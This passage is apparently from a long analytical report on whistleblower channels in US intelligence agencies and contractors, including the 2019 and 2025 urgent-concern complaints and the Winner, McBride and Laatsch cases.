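There is a serious argument for keeping reprisal disputes at secret agencies out of court. To decide whether an employee reasonably believed a programme was illegal, a court has to know what the programme does. The agency may have to produce classified evidence to show that the belief was unreasonable or that the dismissal had another reason. If it cannot do so safely, it may have to settle a weak claim or lose a case it should have won. Employees could exploit this by demanding documents they knew the agency would never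 release.

The case against court review is strongest for clearances. Officials who decide on a clearance predict whether someone can be trusted with secrets, often from incomplete evidence. If a court wrongly restores access, the damage may be irreversible. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), holding that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the substance of a clearance decision. An inspector general, by contrast, has investigators with security clearances who can examine the evidence inside the agency.

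POGO replies that the 2008 rights caused no known harm to national security and did not flood the courts. The small number of cases supports the claim about the courts, but it is weaker evidence about secrecy, because POGO, which campaigns for these rights, does not say how many of the 25 cases came from intelligence work or needed classified evidence. One case about a surveillance programme could have posed far more difficulty than a few contract disputes.

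The government also accepts some of these risks when it wants to punish a leaker, as when it prosecuted Drake and Manning in cases involving classified material. Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court routinely read secret evidence. A cleared judge sitting in private without a jury could safely hear many reprisal claims, especially disputes about ordinary facts, such as whether a manager wrote a bad review before or after learning of a complaint.

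Secrecy explains the lack of a public jury trial better than it explains the agency head's power to reject a panel's findings. The three inspectors general on the panel can already read the classified file. If they conclude that an agency dismissed someone in reprisal, a binding order for back pay would reveal no secrets and would not return the person to a job with access to them. An agency head might reasonably keep the final decision on access to secrets, but there is much less reason to extend that power to compensation.

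### What contractors can enforce in 2026

Employees of most federal contractors can take a reprisal claim to a jury. According to the National Law Review, they generally have three years to complain to an inspector general and may later sue in federal court for reinstatement, back pay and legal fees. No employment agreement can waive these rights. But the two statutes that provide them do not apply to the intelligence community. An engineer who reports fraud on an NSA contract therefore cannot use these statutes, even though a colleague at the same company who reports fraud on an army logistics contract can.

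The colleague has to rely on two provisions that Congress extended to contractor employees in 2018, both reproduced in *Selected Excerpts* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Section 3234 of title 50 of the U.S. Code bars a contractor's managers from punishing an employee for a lawful report to an authorised recipient, and section 3341(j) bars agency officials from taking away the employee's clearance in retaliation. Section 110 strengthened the employee's case before an inspector general, but it did not add a right to sue under either provision or restore the jury trial that the 2008 act had offered.

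The 2018 wording also leaves gaps that an employee could easily miss:

- **Ordinary supervisors.** Directive 19 protects reports to a direct supervisor, but section 3234 requires the report to go to a senior official, an inspector general, an intelligence committee or someone designated to receive it.
- **Direct contact with Congress.** Section 3234 protects a lawful report to a member of an intelligence committee. The list in section 3341(j) protects contact with Congress only through the urgent-concern procedure, so the employee might keep the job but lose the clearance needed to do it.
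- **Orders from the agency.** A contractor may not punish an employee merely because an official asks it to, but it may do so if the official gives a mandatory order within his or her authority. The ban for contractor employees in section 3234 applies to the contractor's managers, not to the official who gives the order.

The changes would have helped Snowden only if he had made a formal complaint. If he had reasonably believed the telephone records programme was illegal and taken evidence about it to the NSA's inspector general, the 2018 text would have barred Booz Allen from dismissing him and the NSA from withdrawing his clearance in reprisal. It would not have protected him for talking to co-workers or emailing the NSA's lawyers, unless the agency had designated those people to receive disclosures.

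Legal protection also does little for employees who do not know about it. In August 2026, Wagner reported an inspector general's finding that the NSA's secrecy agreements left out the required statement of whistleblower rights (*NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*, 2026). The agency was also failing to educate workers about those rights, according to Wagner's *Watchdog* (2026). Someone who has signed a broad promise of secrecy may assume that it forbids a lawful report to an inspector general. An NSA official had admitted to a similar gap in staff briefings in 2014.

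The omission could soon matter beyond the NSA. In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets employment rules for the civil service, proposed a standard non-disclosure agreement that any federal agency could adopt. NPR's *To stop leaks, the Trump administration wants federal workers to sign NDAs* (2026) reports that the office cited recent leaks about immigration enforcement and an American raid on Venezuela. The office said the agreement would create no new restrictions and employees could still make whistleblower disclosures. Ray Limon, a former government lawyer and personnel official, feared that its broad wording on internal operations would also discourage lawful reports.

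Congress has meanwhile been arguing over whether to strengthen the law. Senator Wyden voted in committee against the intelligence bill for 2027, partly because it left out whistleblower protections that had bipartisan support in the committee's earlier bills. He called the omission "especially troubling" during an administration that he accused of many abuses, Gorge News Center reported. His statement did not list the missing provisions, so it is unclear how much they would have helped contractor employees. He also objected to the bill ending Senate confirmation for the chief lawyers of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who advise on whether secret programmes are legal.

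### Executive Order 14438

Executive Order 14438, which President Trump signed on 20 November 2026, could make it harder for contractor employees to report to Congress. It requires contractors and subcontractors to tell the White House and their agency immediately about any congressional request concerning their work for the executive branch or their communications with it. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the President's power to keep some government communications confidential. A company that refuses could lose its contract or its eligibility for future ones.

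The administration says the order will protect confidential information and make contracting more efficient. According to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026), the administration reasons that officials need to discuss sensitive matters with contractors without fear that the information will reach Congress before the executive branch can claim privilege. It also argues that when companies answer Congress on their own, the government may have to intervene or go to court separately each time.

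Democrats, who were to take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and planned to investigate federal contracts, called the order an attack on oversight. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) quotes Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, calling the order "totally unprecedented and blatantly unlawful". Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) warns that companies could face contempt proceedings if they obey the White House and lose contracts if they obey Congress.

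The order does not mention individual employees, and it cannot override the statutes that protect them, as an NSA lawyer had confirmed to Snowden in 2013. Section 3234 should therefore still protect an intelligence contractor's employee who lawfully takes evidence to a member of an intelligence committee.

In practice the employee may be more exposed. If committee staff follow up a tip by asking the company for records, the company must notify the White House and the agency, and the request may reveal who supplied the tip. The National Law Review analysis also finds it unclear whether a committee's approach to an individual employee counts as a "congressional request". A cautious company might tell staff to refer every contact with Congress to its lawyers, which would remove the confidentiality a worried employee needs.

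A company that punished an employee after an instruction from the White House might also invoke the exception for mandatory orders, which appears in both section 3234 and the general contractor statutes. According to the National Law Review, no court has decided whether an instruction under the new order would qualify. The Office of Management and Budget is supposed to write guidance for agencies on applying the order, but Trump set no deadline.

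## The intelligence complaints of 2019 and 2025

In August 2019 an intelligence employee reported President Trump for pressing Ukraine to investigate a political rival. In May 2025 another filed a complaint against Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, alleging that an intelligence report had been restricted for political reasons. Both used the urgent-concern procedure, the legal route to the congressional intelligence committees, and no evidence has emerged that either gave classified material to a journalist. Members of Congress read the first complaint after 44 days and the second after 257.

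| Step | 2019 complaint | 2025 complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The employee completes the complaint | 12 August | 21 May |
| The inspector general makes a first decision | 26 August: urgent and apparently credible | 4 June: urgent if true, credibility unclear |
| Someone tries to reach Congress | 9 September: the inspector general tells a House committee that the complaint exists | 6 June: the employee asks how to contact the committees securely |
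| The press reports on it in detail | 18 September | 2 February 2026 |
| Members of Congress read it | 25 September | From 2 February 2026 |

### The call with Zelensky

On 25 July 2019, Trump asked President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine for a "favor" in a phone call. He wanted Zelensky to announce an investigation of Democrats, including presidential candidate Joe Biden (Klepper, 2026, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*). The CIA officer who filed the complaint had not heard the call but learned of it from colleagues.

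Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, found the complaint urgent and apparently credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence. Maguire did not forward it to the intelligence committees within the seven days allowed. On 3 September the Justice Department advised that the law did not require him to forward the complaint, because the call was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority.

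The complaint might have stopped there if Atkinson had not told the House Intelligence Committee on 9 September that an urgent concern existed, though he did not describe it. The committee's Democratic chairman, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena four days later, and on 18 September the Washington Post reported that the complaint involved Trump and a foreign leader. The White House published a record of the call on 25 September and let the committees read the complaint. The public could read it the next day, 45 days after the complainant filed it. NTD's *Ukraine complaint is an anomaly in a system that repeatedly failed whistleblowers* calls this fast by the standards of the intelligence agencies. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

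Trump said he deserved to meet his accuser, and some of his supporters circulated a name. The complainant's lawyers told Maguire that they feared for their client's safety. The ban on reprisal offers little protection against public exposure. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022) lists questions raised about the law, including whether whistleblowers should have a right to anonymity and what they could do if someone identified them.

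On 3 April 2020 Trump told Congress that he no longer had full confidence in Atkinson and was removing him. The law required Trump to notify Congress, but it did not let Congress or a court block the removal of an inspector general who had forwarded an unwelcome complaint.

### The dispute over second-hand evidence

On 13 April 2026 Gabbard's office reopened the argument about Atkinson's review by releasing his interview records and transcripts of his closed testimony to the House committee. The accompanying statement, ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), accuses him of relying on second-hand evidence from biased witnesses.

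According to the statement, Atkinson's staff interviewed only four people: the complainant, a friend of the complainant who had discussed the matter before the filing, and two character references. The complainant had written on a form, "I do not have direct knowledge of private comments or communications by the President," and the friend admitted having to "read between the lines" of the call. The statement also says that Atkinson knew from the start that a record of the call existed but never asked for it, and that the complainant had spoken to Democratic committee staff before filing. The complainant did not tell the investigators this when they asked who else knew, and admitted it in October 2019 after the press reported it.

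The concealed contact is the most damaging of these points, because an inspector general judging credibility needs to know whom the complainant has already approached. The objection to second-hand evidence is weaker. Under the statute, the inspector general decides whether a complaint "appears credible", and Atkinson told the committee that he had not investigated whether all the alleged acts took place. Once the White House published the record, anyone could read Trump's request to Zelensky, and the case no longer rested on what the complainant's colleagues had said.

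A rule requiring first-hand knowledge would also exclude many valid complaints, because secrecy rules let few people witness any given decision. But a system that accepts hearsay needs some check on rumour. Requesting the record of the call would have been an obvious check, although the White House might not have supplied it within the 14-day review period.

The standard matters more now than it did in 2019. Since the amendment of March 2022, the Justice Department cannot overrule a finding like Atkinson's, but nobody else in the executive branch can correct an inspector general who reads the law too narrowly. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes a complaint about abuse of authority that the present inspector general, Christopher Fox, found not urgent, partly because the complainant lacked "direct, firsthand knowledge of officials' intent". Complainants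 can rarely have such knowledge, and the legal definition does not require it.

His office received seven urgent-concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026. He found that three were not urgent. Two came from ineligible complainants, one was withdrawn, and one remained open. None reached Congress in that period.

### The complaint against Gabbard

According to Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, the 2025 complaint alleged that the distribution of a highly classified report had been "restricted for political purposes" and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department. The Associated Press, in *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026), reports that these lawyers worked in Gabbard's office, while the Freedom of the Press Foundation,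 an advocacy group, says the second allegation concerns a different, unnamed agency.

Whistleblower Aid (2026), a non-profit that represents the complainant, gave the complainant's side in a letter to Gabbard's general counsel. Andrew Bakaj, one of the letter's two signatories, had also represented the 2019 complainant. According to the letter, the complainant sent the inspector general's office a single page in mid-April 2025 and deliberately left out the most restricted information. Investigators then asked for the underlying evidence, and the complainant completed the submission on 21 May.

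In between, on 9 May, Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office. He reported to her, and Stephen Lynch, a Democratic congressman, warned that the arrangement threatened the office's independence. Gabbard's press secretary replied that Kirk was part of a transition team and had found "overwhelming and intentional politicization" there. The timing is awkward for Gabbard, but there is no public evidence that Kirk handled the complaint or that she knew of it when she appointed him.

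Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided on 4 June that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not tell whether they were credible. The complainant learned this on 6 June and the same day asked for the required directions on how to contact the committees securely. Three days later Johnson received new evidence and found the first allegation not credible, but she still could not assess the second.

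Nobody told the complainant about this second finding, although the three-day notice rule seems to cover it. The lawyers discovered it in February 2026. Johnson's office closed the case that June without further investigation, so it never resolved the allegation about the unreported crime.

The complainant still had the right to go to Congress after both findings, but could not use it without Gabbard's directions. The inspector general's office asked for them at least once a month. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* reports the reasons Fox later gave the committees for the delay: lawyers in Gabbard's office needed special clearance to read the file, the classification was complex, the government shut down for 43 days from 1 October, and Gabbard's office changed general counsel.

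Fox took over in late October. He was a former aide to Gabbard, and the Senate had confirmed him 51 to 47 on party lines. On 4 December he and the new general counsel, Jack Dever, raised the matter with Gabbard. She said nobody had told her that the directions were outstanding and promised to supply them. Later that day Dever said White House lawyers first had to consider executive privilege. Gabbard gave her approval on 30 January 2026.

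It covered only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. Fox began hand-carrying the complaint to them on the evening of 2 February. They could read it but not keep it.

### Gabbard's explanation

The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint* reports a post on X in which Gabbard called the accusation that she had hidden the complaint "a blatant lie". She said she had never possessed it and had first seen it two weeks earlier, when she reviewed it to decide how to share it. By her account, the inspector general had kept it in a safe because the complainant had put highly sensitive intelligence in the complaint itself. She added that the 21-day timetable applied only to complaints that an inspector general found both urgent and credible.

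Gabbard has a good case on the timetable. Johnson never found the complaint credible, and the statute sets no deadline for giving directions on secure contact. Gabbard's lawyers relied on the lack of a deadline. The complainant's lawyers conceded that this argument might be "technically correct" but said no reasonable person would read the law as allowing an indefinite wait.

Her claim that neither inspector general found the complaint credible is true but incomplete, because Johnson had been unable to judge the second allegation. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, went further, saying that Fox had re-reviewed the complaint and reached the same conclusion as Johnson. But Fox had written that he would probably have found the complaint not urgent, which is a separate question from whether it was true. Fox sent it to Congress because he felt bound by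 his predecessor's decision.

The two sides also disagree about who made the complaint hard to handle. Dever wrote that the complainant had taken the "unprecedented step" of putting highly classified intelligence in the intake form. The lawyers replied that the form was the single, cautiously worded page from April and that investigators had requested everything else. The file is secret, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. If the lawyers are right, the complainant's cooperation with the investigators helped create the reason for the delay.

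Even after Fox delivered the complaint, the complainant could not brief the committees. Dever maintained that showing the complaint to eight leaders had satisfied the law, and that the complainant could tell Congress only that a complaint existed. The complainant's lawyers insisted that their client had a statutory right to take the contents to the committees, and threatened to sue.

Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, took the complainant's side in a letter of 24 February. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) reproduces the letter. They wrote that the complainant still had no directions, that the copy they had read was heavily redacted, and that Gabbard's office had refused to show them the underlying intelligence report, citing executive privilege. They called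 this use of the privilege unprecedented and asked whether the President had asserted it himself.

The congressional leaders who could read the complaint therefore could not check it against the document it was about. Himes told CNN he was concerned about both the contents and the delay. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, thought the complaint looked like an attempt by the President's critics to undermine him.

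### What moved the complaints

Gabbard gave her approval in the 2025 case three days before the first article on the complaint appeared, in the Wall Street Journal on 2 February. The press therefore may not have forced both complaints into the open, although the Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the 2025 complaint's release to a series of front-page articles. Reporters may have questioned her office before she gave her approval, though nobody has shown that they did. The article could still have hastened the delivery, which began the same day. Gabbard's office released Fox's letter the next evening.

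Pressure from Congress better explains the approval. Warner said it took the Gang of Eight "six months of negotiation" with Gabbard to obtain the complaint, so the talks would have begun around August 2025. If he was right, it is hard to see how she could have been unaware of the problem until December, although she may have known about the complaint without knowing that the law required directions from her. The complainant's lawyers had also copied both committees on a letter to her in November.

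In 2019 the press probably mattered more. Maguire was still withholding the complaint when the Washington Post published its report, and the White House released the complaint a week later. But the House committee had already issued its subpoena, so the reporting doesn't fully explain the release.

Party control also helps explain the difference in speed. Schiff could issue a subpoena because his party controlled the House. Warner and Himes were in the minority in 2025 and could do little more than negotiate and write letters. An employee deciding whether to trust the channel would have to consider which party controlled Congress, which has nothing to do with the merits of the complaint.

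Both complaints also depended on people with an interest in stopping them. The President whom the complainant had accused could fire Maguire, and Gabbard controlled the next step of a complaint against herself. Fox has described a similar weakness in his office's other work. He wrote in his semiannual report that investigators often need help from agency units led by the subjects of an inquiry to obtain records, "creating opportunities for concealment or obstruction". He asked Congress for other new powers, but not for a deadline for the Director to issue directions.

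Despite these obstacles, the 2019 complainant started a public debate based on the original document through an official channel, which Snowden thought only a leak could do. This required an inspector general willing to inform Congress, a House majority hostile to the President, and a President who decided to publish the record of his own call. The 2025 complainant had none of these, and eight leaders read a redacted complaint in private.

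### How agencies decide reprisal claims

The most detailed figures on what happens to employees who say they suffered retaliation for reporting come from a review that the intelligence community inspector general's office never published. The Daily Beast's *US intelligence shut downs damning report on whistleblower retaliation* describes the review's records, which cover 190 reprisal claims at six agencies from 2010 to 2016.

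The agencies' inspectors general investigated 61 of the claims, including 12 of 56 at the NSA and 13 of 62 at the CIA. They rejected 57 and upheld one, or about 0.5 per cent of all the claims. The successful claim, at the Defense Intelligence Agency, took 742 days. That figure follows The Daily Beast, which saw the review's memoranda; NTD gives 742 days as the average wait.

A low success rate does not prove that the agencies decided the claims wrongly. Some claimants may have had real performance problems, and a link between a report and a missed promotion is hard to prove. Many of the claims may also date from before Directive 19, so the totals are a poor test of it. The reviewers' other findings are more troubling. They found no clear standard of proof, and the investigation manuals barely covered reprisal. Agencies also judged their inspectors general mainly by how much money they saved,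 while a successful reprisal claim could cost the agency back pay.

Wayne Stone, the office's new acting head, halted the review in April 2017, when the report was almost finished, after learning that one of the six reviewers was suing the CIA over alleged reprisal. The reviewer had a clear conflict of interest and should have disclosed it. But Rob Johnson, a former deputy head of the office, said that one person could hardly have corrupted a report built on verifiable numbers, and he broadly confirmed its findings. According to an internal memo, the office's general counsel had urged the reviewers at the outset to reach a positive conclusion.

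One claimant did win on appeal, an NSA employee who reported wasteful spending on a conference and alleged that the agency's inspector general, George Ellard, then retaliated. The Defense Department's inspector general rejected the claim, but the first external panel under Directive 19 reversed that decision, and the NSA's director moved to dismiss Ellard. An investigator at the Government Accountability Project told The Daily Beast that the case soured other inspectors general on the directive, because they had expected the first offender to be a manager.

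The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published later figures on speed in *Whistleblower Protection* (2020). The report examined six intelligence watchdogs that opened 960 investigations from complaints received between October 2016 and September 2018. By August 2019 they had closed 873, and the average time ranged from 113 to 410 days across the six offices. The other 87 had been open for an average of 589 days. These figures cover every kind of complaint, but investigators told the GAO that reprisal cases were among the most complicated and often took longer.

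The recent record of Fox's office resembles the older one, though the numbers are small. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the office completed six reprisal investigations and rejected five of the claims. It partly upheld the sixth, from an employee who alleged unpaid work and two denied promotions. Two of the rejected claims came from CIA employees who said they had suffered reprisals partly for using the urgent-concern procedure. Four of the six case numbers begin with 23, which suggests those cases opened in 2023 and took about two years or more.

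The guidance that GAO described gave the inspector general 45 days to decide whether to convene an external panel. At the end of March 2026, Fox's office was still evaluating 28 requests. Only five requests had arrived in the previous six months, so at least 23 had been pending for longer than that. One former employee used the urgent-concern procedure to allege that an officer had wrongly refused a panel. Fox's office replied that the complainant had no standing to use that procedure, but it reviewed its handling of panel requests and transferred them to its lawyers.

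## Reality Winner, David McBride and Nathan Laatsch

Unlike the intelligence employees who complained through the official procedure in 2019 and 2025, three other people with access to secrets went outside it. Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, sent a report to journalists in 2017. David McBride, an Australian army lawyer, complained internally and to the police but also gave files to the press. Nathan Laatsch, a civilian at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), offered secrets to a foreign government in 2025.

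### Winner and the election report

Winner, a 25-year-old former air force linguist, worked for the contractor Pluribus International at an NSA site in Georgia. On 9 May 2017 she printed a four-day-old top-secret NSA report, which she later mailed to The Intercept. The report described how Russian military intelligence had targeted an American supplier of voting software and then, shortly before the 2016 election, sent deceptive emails to more than 100 local election officials.

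The Intercept showed the government a copy of the report to check that it was genuine. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out. Six people had printed the report, and Winner had used her work computer to email The Intercept. FBI agents questioned her at home on 3 June, two days before the story appeared.

Winner told the agents that she had felt hopeless. People had been arguing for months about Russian interference, and she could not see why this evidence was not public. She said she "wasn't trying to be a Snowden". She also mentioned making formal complaints at work, but these were about the office televisions showing Fox News. She is not known to have taken the report, or her worries about it, to an inspector general or Congress.

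Winner had little protection, because Congress did not extend the ban on reprisals to cover intelligence contractors' employees until January 2018. She could still have gone to the intelligence committees under the 1998 Act, and both were already investigating Russian interference.

It is harder to say what Winner would have reported. The NSA had done its job by detecting the attack and writing it up. She could have argued that failing to warn election officials was a serious deficiency, and an inspector general could quickly have asked whether anyone had told them. The Department of Homeland Security did not notify 21 states until that September that Russian hackers had targeted them.

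But Winner wanted the public to know, and the closest official route to that was a classification challenge, in which someone with authorised access to a document argues that it should not be secret. The NSA would probably have opposed releasing the full report, since it showed how much the agency knew about Russian hackers. A declassified summary was more realistic, because the intelligence agencies had published one on Russian interference that January.

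Earlier protection for contractors would probably have changed little, because nothing Winner told the agents suggests that fear of reprisal kept her from reporting. A quick, well-known way to request a public summary might have appealed to her more. In 2018 she pleaded guilty to one Espionage Act count, and a judge sentenced her to 63 months in prison. Prosecutors called it the longest sentence a federal court had imposed for a leak to the media.

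### What McBride objected to

McBride had complained that the military was investigating its soldiers too readily. In July 2017 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) drew on his documents for a series called the Afghan Files. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Dark day for democracy as military whistleblower David McBride imprisoned* (2024), the series showed credible evidence of war crimes by Australian forces. His leak became known for this evidence rather than for his original complaint.

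The fullest account of McBride's complaint is Justice Mossop's sentencing judgment in the ACT Supreme Court, *R v McBride (No 4)* (2024), which draws on facts agreed by both sides. McBride served twice in Afghanistan, the second time as legal officer to a special forces group in 2013. He came to believe that, to satisfy politicians and the press, commanders were ordering murder investigations after civilian deaths when there was no reasonable suspicion of a crime. One example was a bullet that passed through an armed man and killed an unseen child asleep behind him. In another case, he wrote, investigators interviewed 97 members of the forces and two commanding officers over 14 months before agreeing with a senior commander that a soldier had acted in self-defence.

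In May 2014 McBride took his concerns to the Australian Federal Police and to the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, the military's watchdog. The police met him within two days, told him he had not described a crime, and referred him to the inspector-general. His supervisor also thought the inspector-general was the right place to take his concerns. One senior officer asked him forcefully what he was trying to achieve but did not tell him to stop, and the army let him prepare the complaint during working hours.

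The inspector-general's staff identified 65 concerns in McBride's submission. A former judge and a navy captain investigated these concerns and interviewed him. They could not substantiate many of them, but found that some of the military police's search warrants were invalid because they named the wrong offence. McBride read their report in late 2015 and raised no concerns about it with the inspector-general's office.

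| Date | Official complaint | Unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | McBride writes to the inspector-general and the police | He begins taking documents home |
| 15 August 2014 | He delivers his full submission, with 86 supporting documents | |
| Late 2014 or early 2015 | The inspector-general is still considering the complaint | He gives the submission and documents to the journalists Chris Masters and Andrew Clark, who publish nothing |
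| 21 August 2015 | He learns the outcome | |
| April 2016 | | He starts a public website about his concerns |
| May 2016 | | He gives the same folders, with additional documents, to Daniel Oakes of the ABC |

McBride first went to journalists before he knew the result, so he cannot have been reacting to it. When he met Oakes, he had known it for almost nine months. He told police that Oakes later warned him that the story would accuse special forces of killing people unnecessarily, "a total opposite" to what McBride had said, and McBride replied, "Never call me again."

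His supporters describe his motives differently. Pearls and Irritations' *David McBride’s trials and travails* cites an affidavit in which he justified his actions partly by saying that Afghan civilians had been murdered. The 2014 submission is better evidence of what he wanted then, since he wrote it before anyone had charged him or published his documents. But he did have a wider concern about dishonesty among senior officers, and told police that the investigations were a symptom of commanders' willingness to sacrifice soldiers to protect their own image.

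The inspector-general's inquiry contradicts the claim in Independent Australia's *Open Letter to A-G Michelle Rowland*, an appeal for clemency from April 2026, that McBride's internal reports "were not acted upon". Major General Paul Brereton, who led the inspector-general's separate inquiry into special forces in Afghanistan, also used some information from McBride's lawful complaint to identify issues to investigate, though McBride had not intended this. Brereton's inquiry began more than a year before the military learned of the leaks, and it later found credible evidence of war crimes. Mossop found that the leaked copies contributed nothing to it.

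### Why Australia's disclosure law did not save him

Australia's whistleblower law for federal officials, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013, covers members of the armed forces. It bans reprisal and also gives immunity from prosecution for a disclosure that meets its terms, which none of the American laws for intelligence staff does for a leak to the press. Except in an emergency, an official who went outside the government in McBride's time had to meet these main conditions:

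- The official had already reported the matter under the Act, and either had reasonable grounds to think the investigation or response inadequate or had waited beyond the time limit.
- The disclosure was not, on balance, against the public interest.
- It revealed no more than was reasonably necessary to show the wrongdoing.
- It contained no intelligence information and did not go to a foreign official.

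McBride probably failed the first condition because of a choice he made in August 2014. The Act did not then cover reports of military misconduct made to the inspector-general, although that office was the obvious place to take them. McBride's submission claimed the Act's protection in its opening summary, but when an investigating officer explained how to have it treated as a disclosure under the Act, he declined and said he preferred the inspector-general to investigate.

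By declining, he also lost the benefit of the Act's deadline, which allowed 90 days for an investigation unless an overseer extended it. Had he accepted, he might have met the first condition by the end of 2014, about when he approached Masters. He would still have struggled to meet the third, because he gave each journalist two folders of mostly secret documents when a few pages about the warrants would have shown the strongest part of his complaint.

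No court ruled on any of this. McBride claimed immunity under the Act in February 2020, but dropped the claim when it came to a hearing in October 2022. He relied instead on the wording of the Defence Act, which punishes members of the forces for passing on military information outside their official duty. He argued that his military oath gave him a duty to disclose what the public interest required. Mossop rejected that argument as the trial began in November 2023. SBS News' *Whistleblower David McBride released from prison after successful parole bid* (2026) reports that the court also let the government withhold evidence on security grounds. McBride pleaded guilty to one count of theft and two of unlawful disclosure.

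On 14 May 2024 Mossop sentenced McBride to five years and eight months in prison, with no parole for 27 months. The judge accepted that McBride had not acted for money or to help an enemy, and that mental illness had made a minor contribution. But McBride had taken 235 documents, 207 of them classified secret, and kept them in plastic tubs in a cupboard while prospective buyers toured his home. Australia had to warn its allies that someone might have read them, though there is no evidence that a stranger did.

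The territory's Court of Appeal dismissed his arguments about the oath and the length of the sentence, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Urgent law reform needed as former army lawyer and whistleblower loses appeal*. Five judges of the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal in *McBride v The King* (2025) because they saw insufficient reason to doubt that decision. McBride left prison on parole on 13 August 2026, after serving the full 27 months. A week later, Gregoire (2026) noted in *Whistleblower David McBride released on parole, protections yet to be strengthened* that the promised changes to the law had still not come.

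### Would a better channel have stopped McBride?

McBride's channel worked better than those available to Drake or Manning. He had time to write his complaint, investigators interviewed him, and the finding was partly in his favour, but he still leaked.

A faster inquiry and a right of appeal to a reviewer outside the military might have helped McBride. He waited a year from his full submission, and a faster inquiry could have given him an answer before he approached Masters. He also believed that the inspector-general was biased and controlled by the Chief of the Defence Force. His lawyers did not try to prove this in court, but he could have raised the suspicion with an outside reviewer.

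Mossop's reading of McBride suggests that neither a quicker inquiry nor an outside appeal would have been enough. He concluded that McBride had become "obsessed with the correctness of his own opinions" and could not accept that he might be wrong. If so, only a channel that agreed with McBride would have satisfied him. The timing fits that view, because he began removing documents in the month he first complained. But he needed documents to support his submission, so the early thefts do not prove that he already planned to leak. The two changes might have prevented the first disclosures, but the meeting with Oakes, long after McBride had read the report, looks much harder to prevent.

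### Laatsch's offer to a foreign government

Laatsch joined the DIA in 2019 as an IT specialist in its Insider Threat Division, which tries to detect employees who might betray secrets. In March 2025, aged 28, he wrote to a friendly foreign government and offered it classified intelligence. He said he did not "agree or align with the values" of the Trump administration, according to The Record's *US military IT specialist arrested for allegedly trying to leak secrets*. An FBI agent posing as a representative of that government replied.

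Laatsch copied classified material by hand at his desk and sometimes hid the notes in his socks or lunchbox. On 1 May he left a thumb drive with nine documents in a park in Arlington, Virginia. On 29 May he transferred another set of files, and agents arrested him. According to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*, news reports identify the country as Germany, though the court documents do not name it.

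Gokmen (2026) reported in *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info* that Laatsch pleaded guilty in August 2026 to transmitting national defence information to a foreign government. He agreed to recommend a sentence of at least 11 years, and prosecutors agreed to seek no more than 18. The maximum sentence is life. The court has scheduled sentencing for 27 January 2027.

Whether Laatsch was a conscience-motivated leaker is debatable. After the first delivery, he said he was interested in citizenship of the foreign country. He wrote that he did not need "material compensation" but was "not opposed to other compensation". An FBI official quoted in Townhall's *Ex-Defense Intelligence Agency Insider Threat Officer Pleads Guilty to Espionage* (2026) accused him of trying to sell secrets to buy citizenship. That fairly describes part of what he did, but he had given his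 political reason in his first approach. The request for citizenship does not show that this motive was false, since someone who rejects their own government may also want to live under another. It does mean that he hoped to gain personally, which Winner and McBride did not.

Laatsch had the strongest formal protection of the three against reprisal because, as a DIA employee, he was covered by Directive 19 and the 2014 statute based on it. But these protect people who report wrongdoing. In the messages quoted by officials and the press, Laatsch expressed disapproval of the administration's values and did not identify an act that an inspector general could have investigated.

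Laatsch's choice of documents also suggests that he was not trying to expose a particular abuse. He told the supposed foreign official that he had included "a decent sample size" to show the range of intelligence products he could access. Winner, by contrast, sent the one report relevant to her concern, and McBride's folders contained the evidence for his complaint.

A better channel for reporting wrongdoing would therefore probably not have stopped Laatsch. A channel for policy dissent, like the State Department's for diplomats, could have let him put his objections on record. But his superiors could lawfully have read them and changed nothing, and no DIA official had the power to change the government he objected to. He could have resigned and criticised the administration in public without disclosing secrets. To keep someone like him from turning to a foreign government, an agency may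 do more good by making it easy to leave, or to move to work without access to secrets, than by improving its complaints procedure.

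## Studies of internal channels and outside disclosure

A handful of cases can show why particular people leaked secrets, but not how many others a better internal channel would have stopped from leaking. Researchers would need to compare how many employees leaked at many organisations, some with good channels and some with bad ones. Nobody appears to have published such a study of bulk leaks. The nearest evidence comes from company hotlines, surveys of federal employees, a programme that pays people to report financial fraud, and research on employees who harm their employers.

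### Company hotlines and lawsuits

The largest study, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), analyses nearly two million internal reports by employees at more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. The reports concerned accounting, theft, safety, harassment and other matters. NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems, supplied the records without names.

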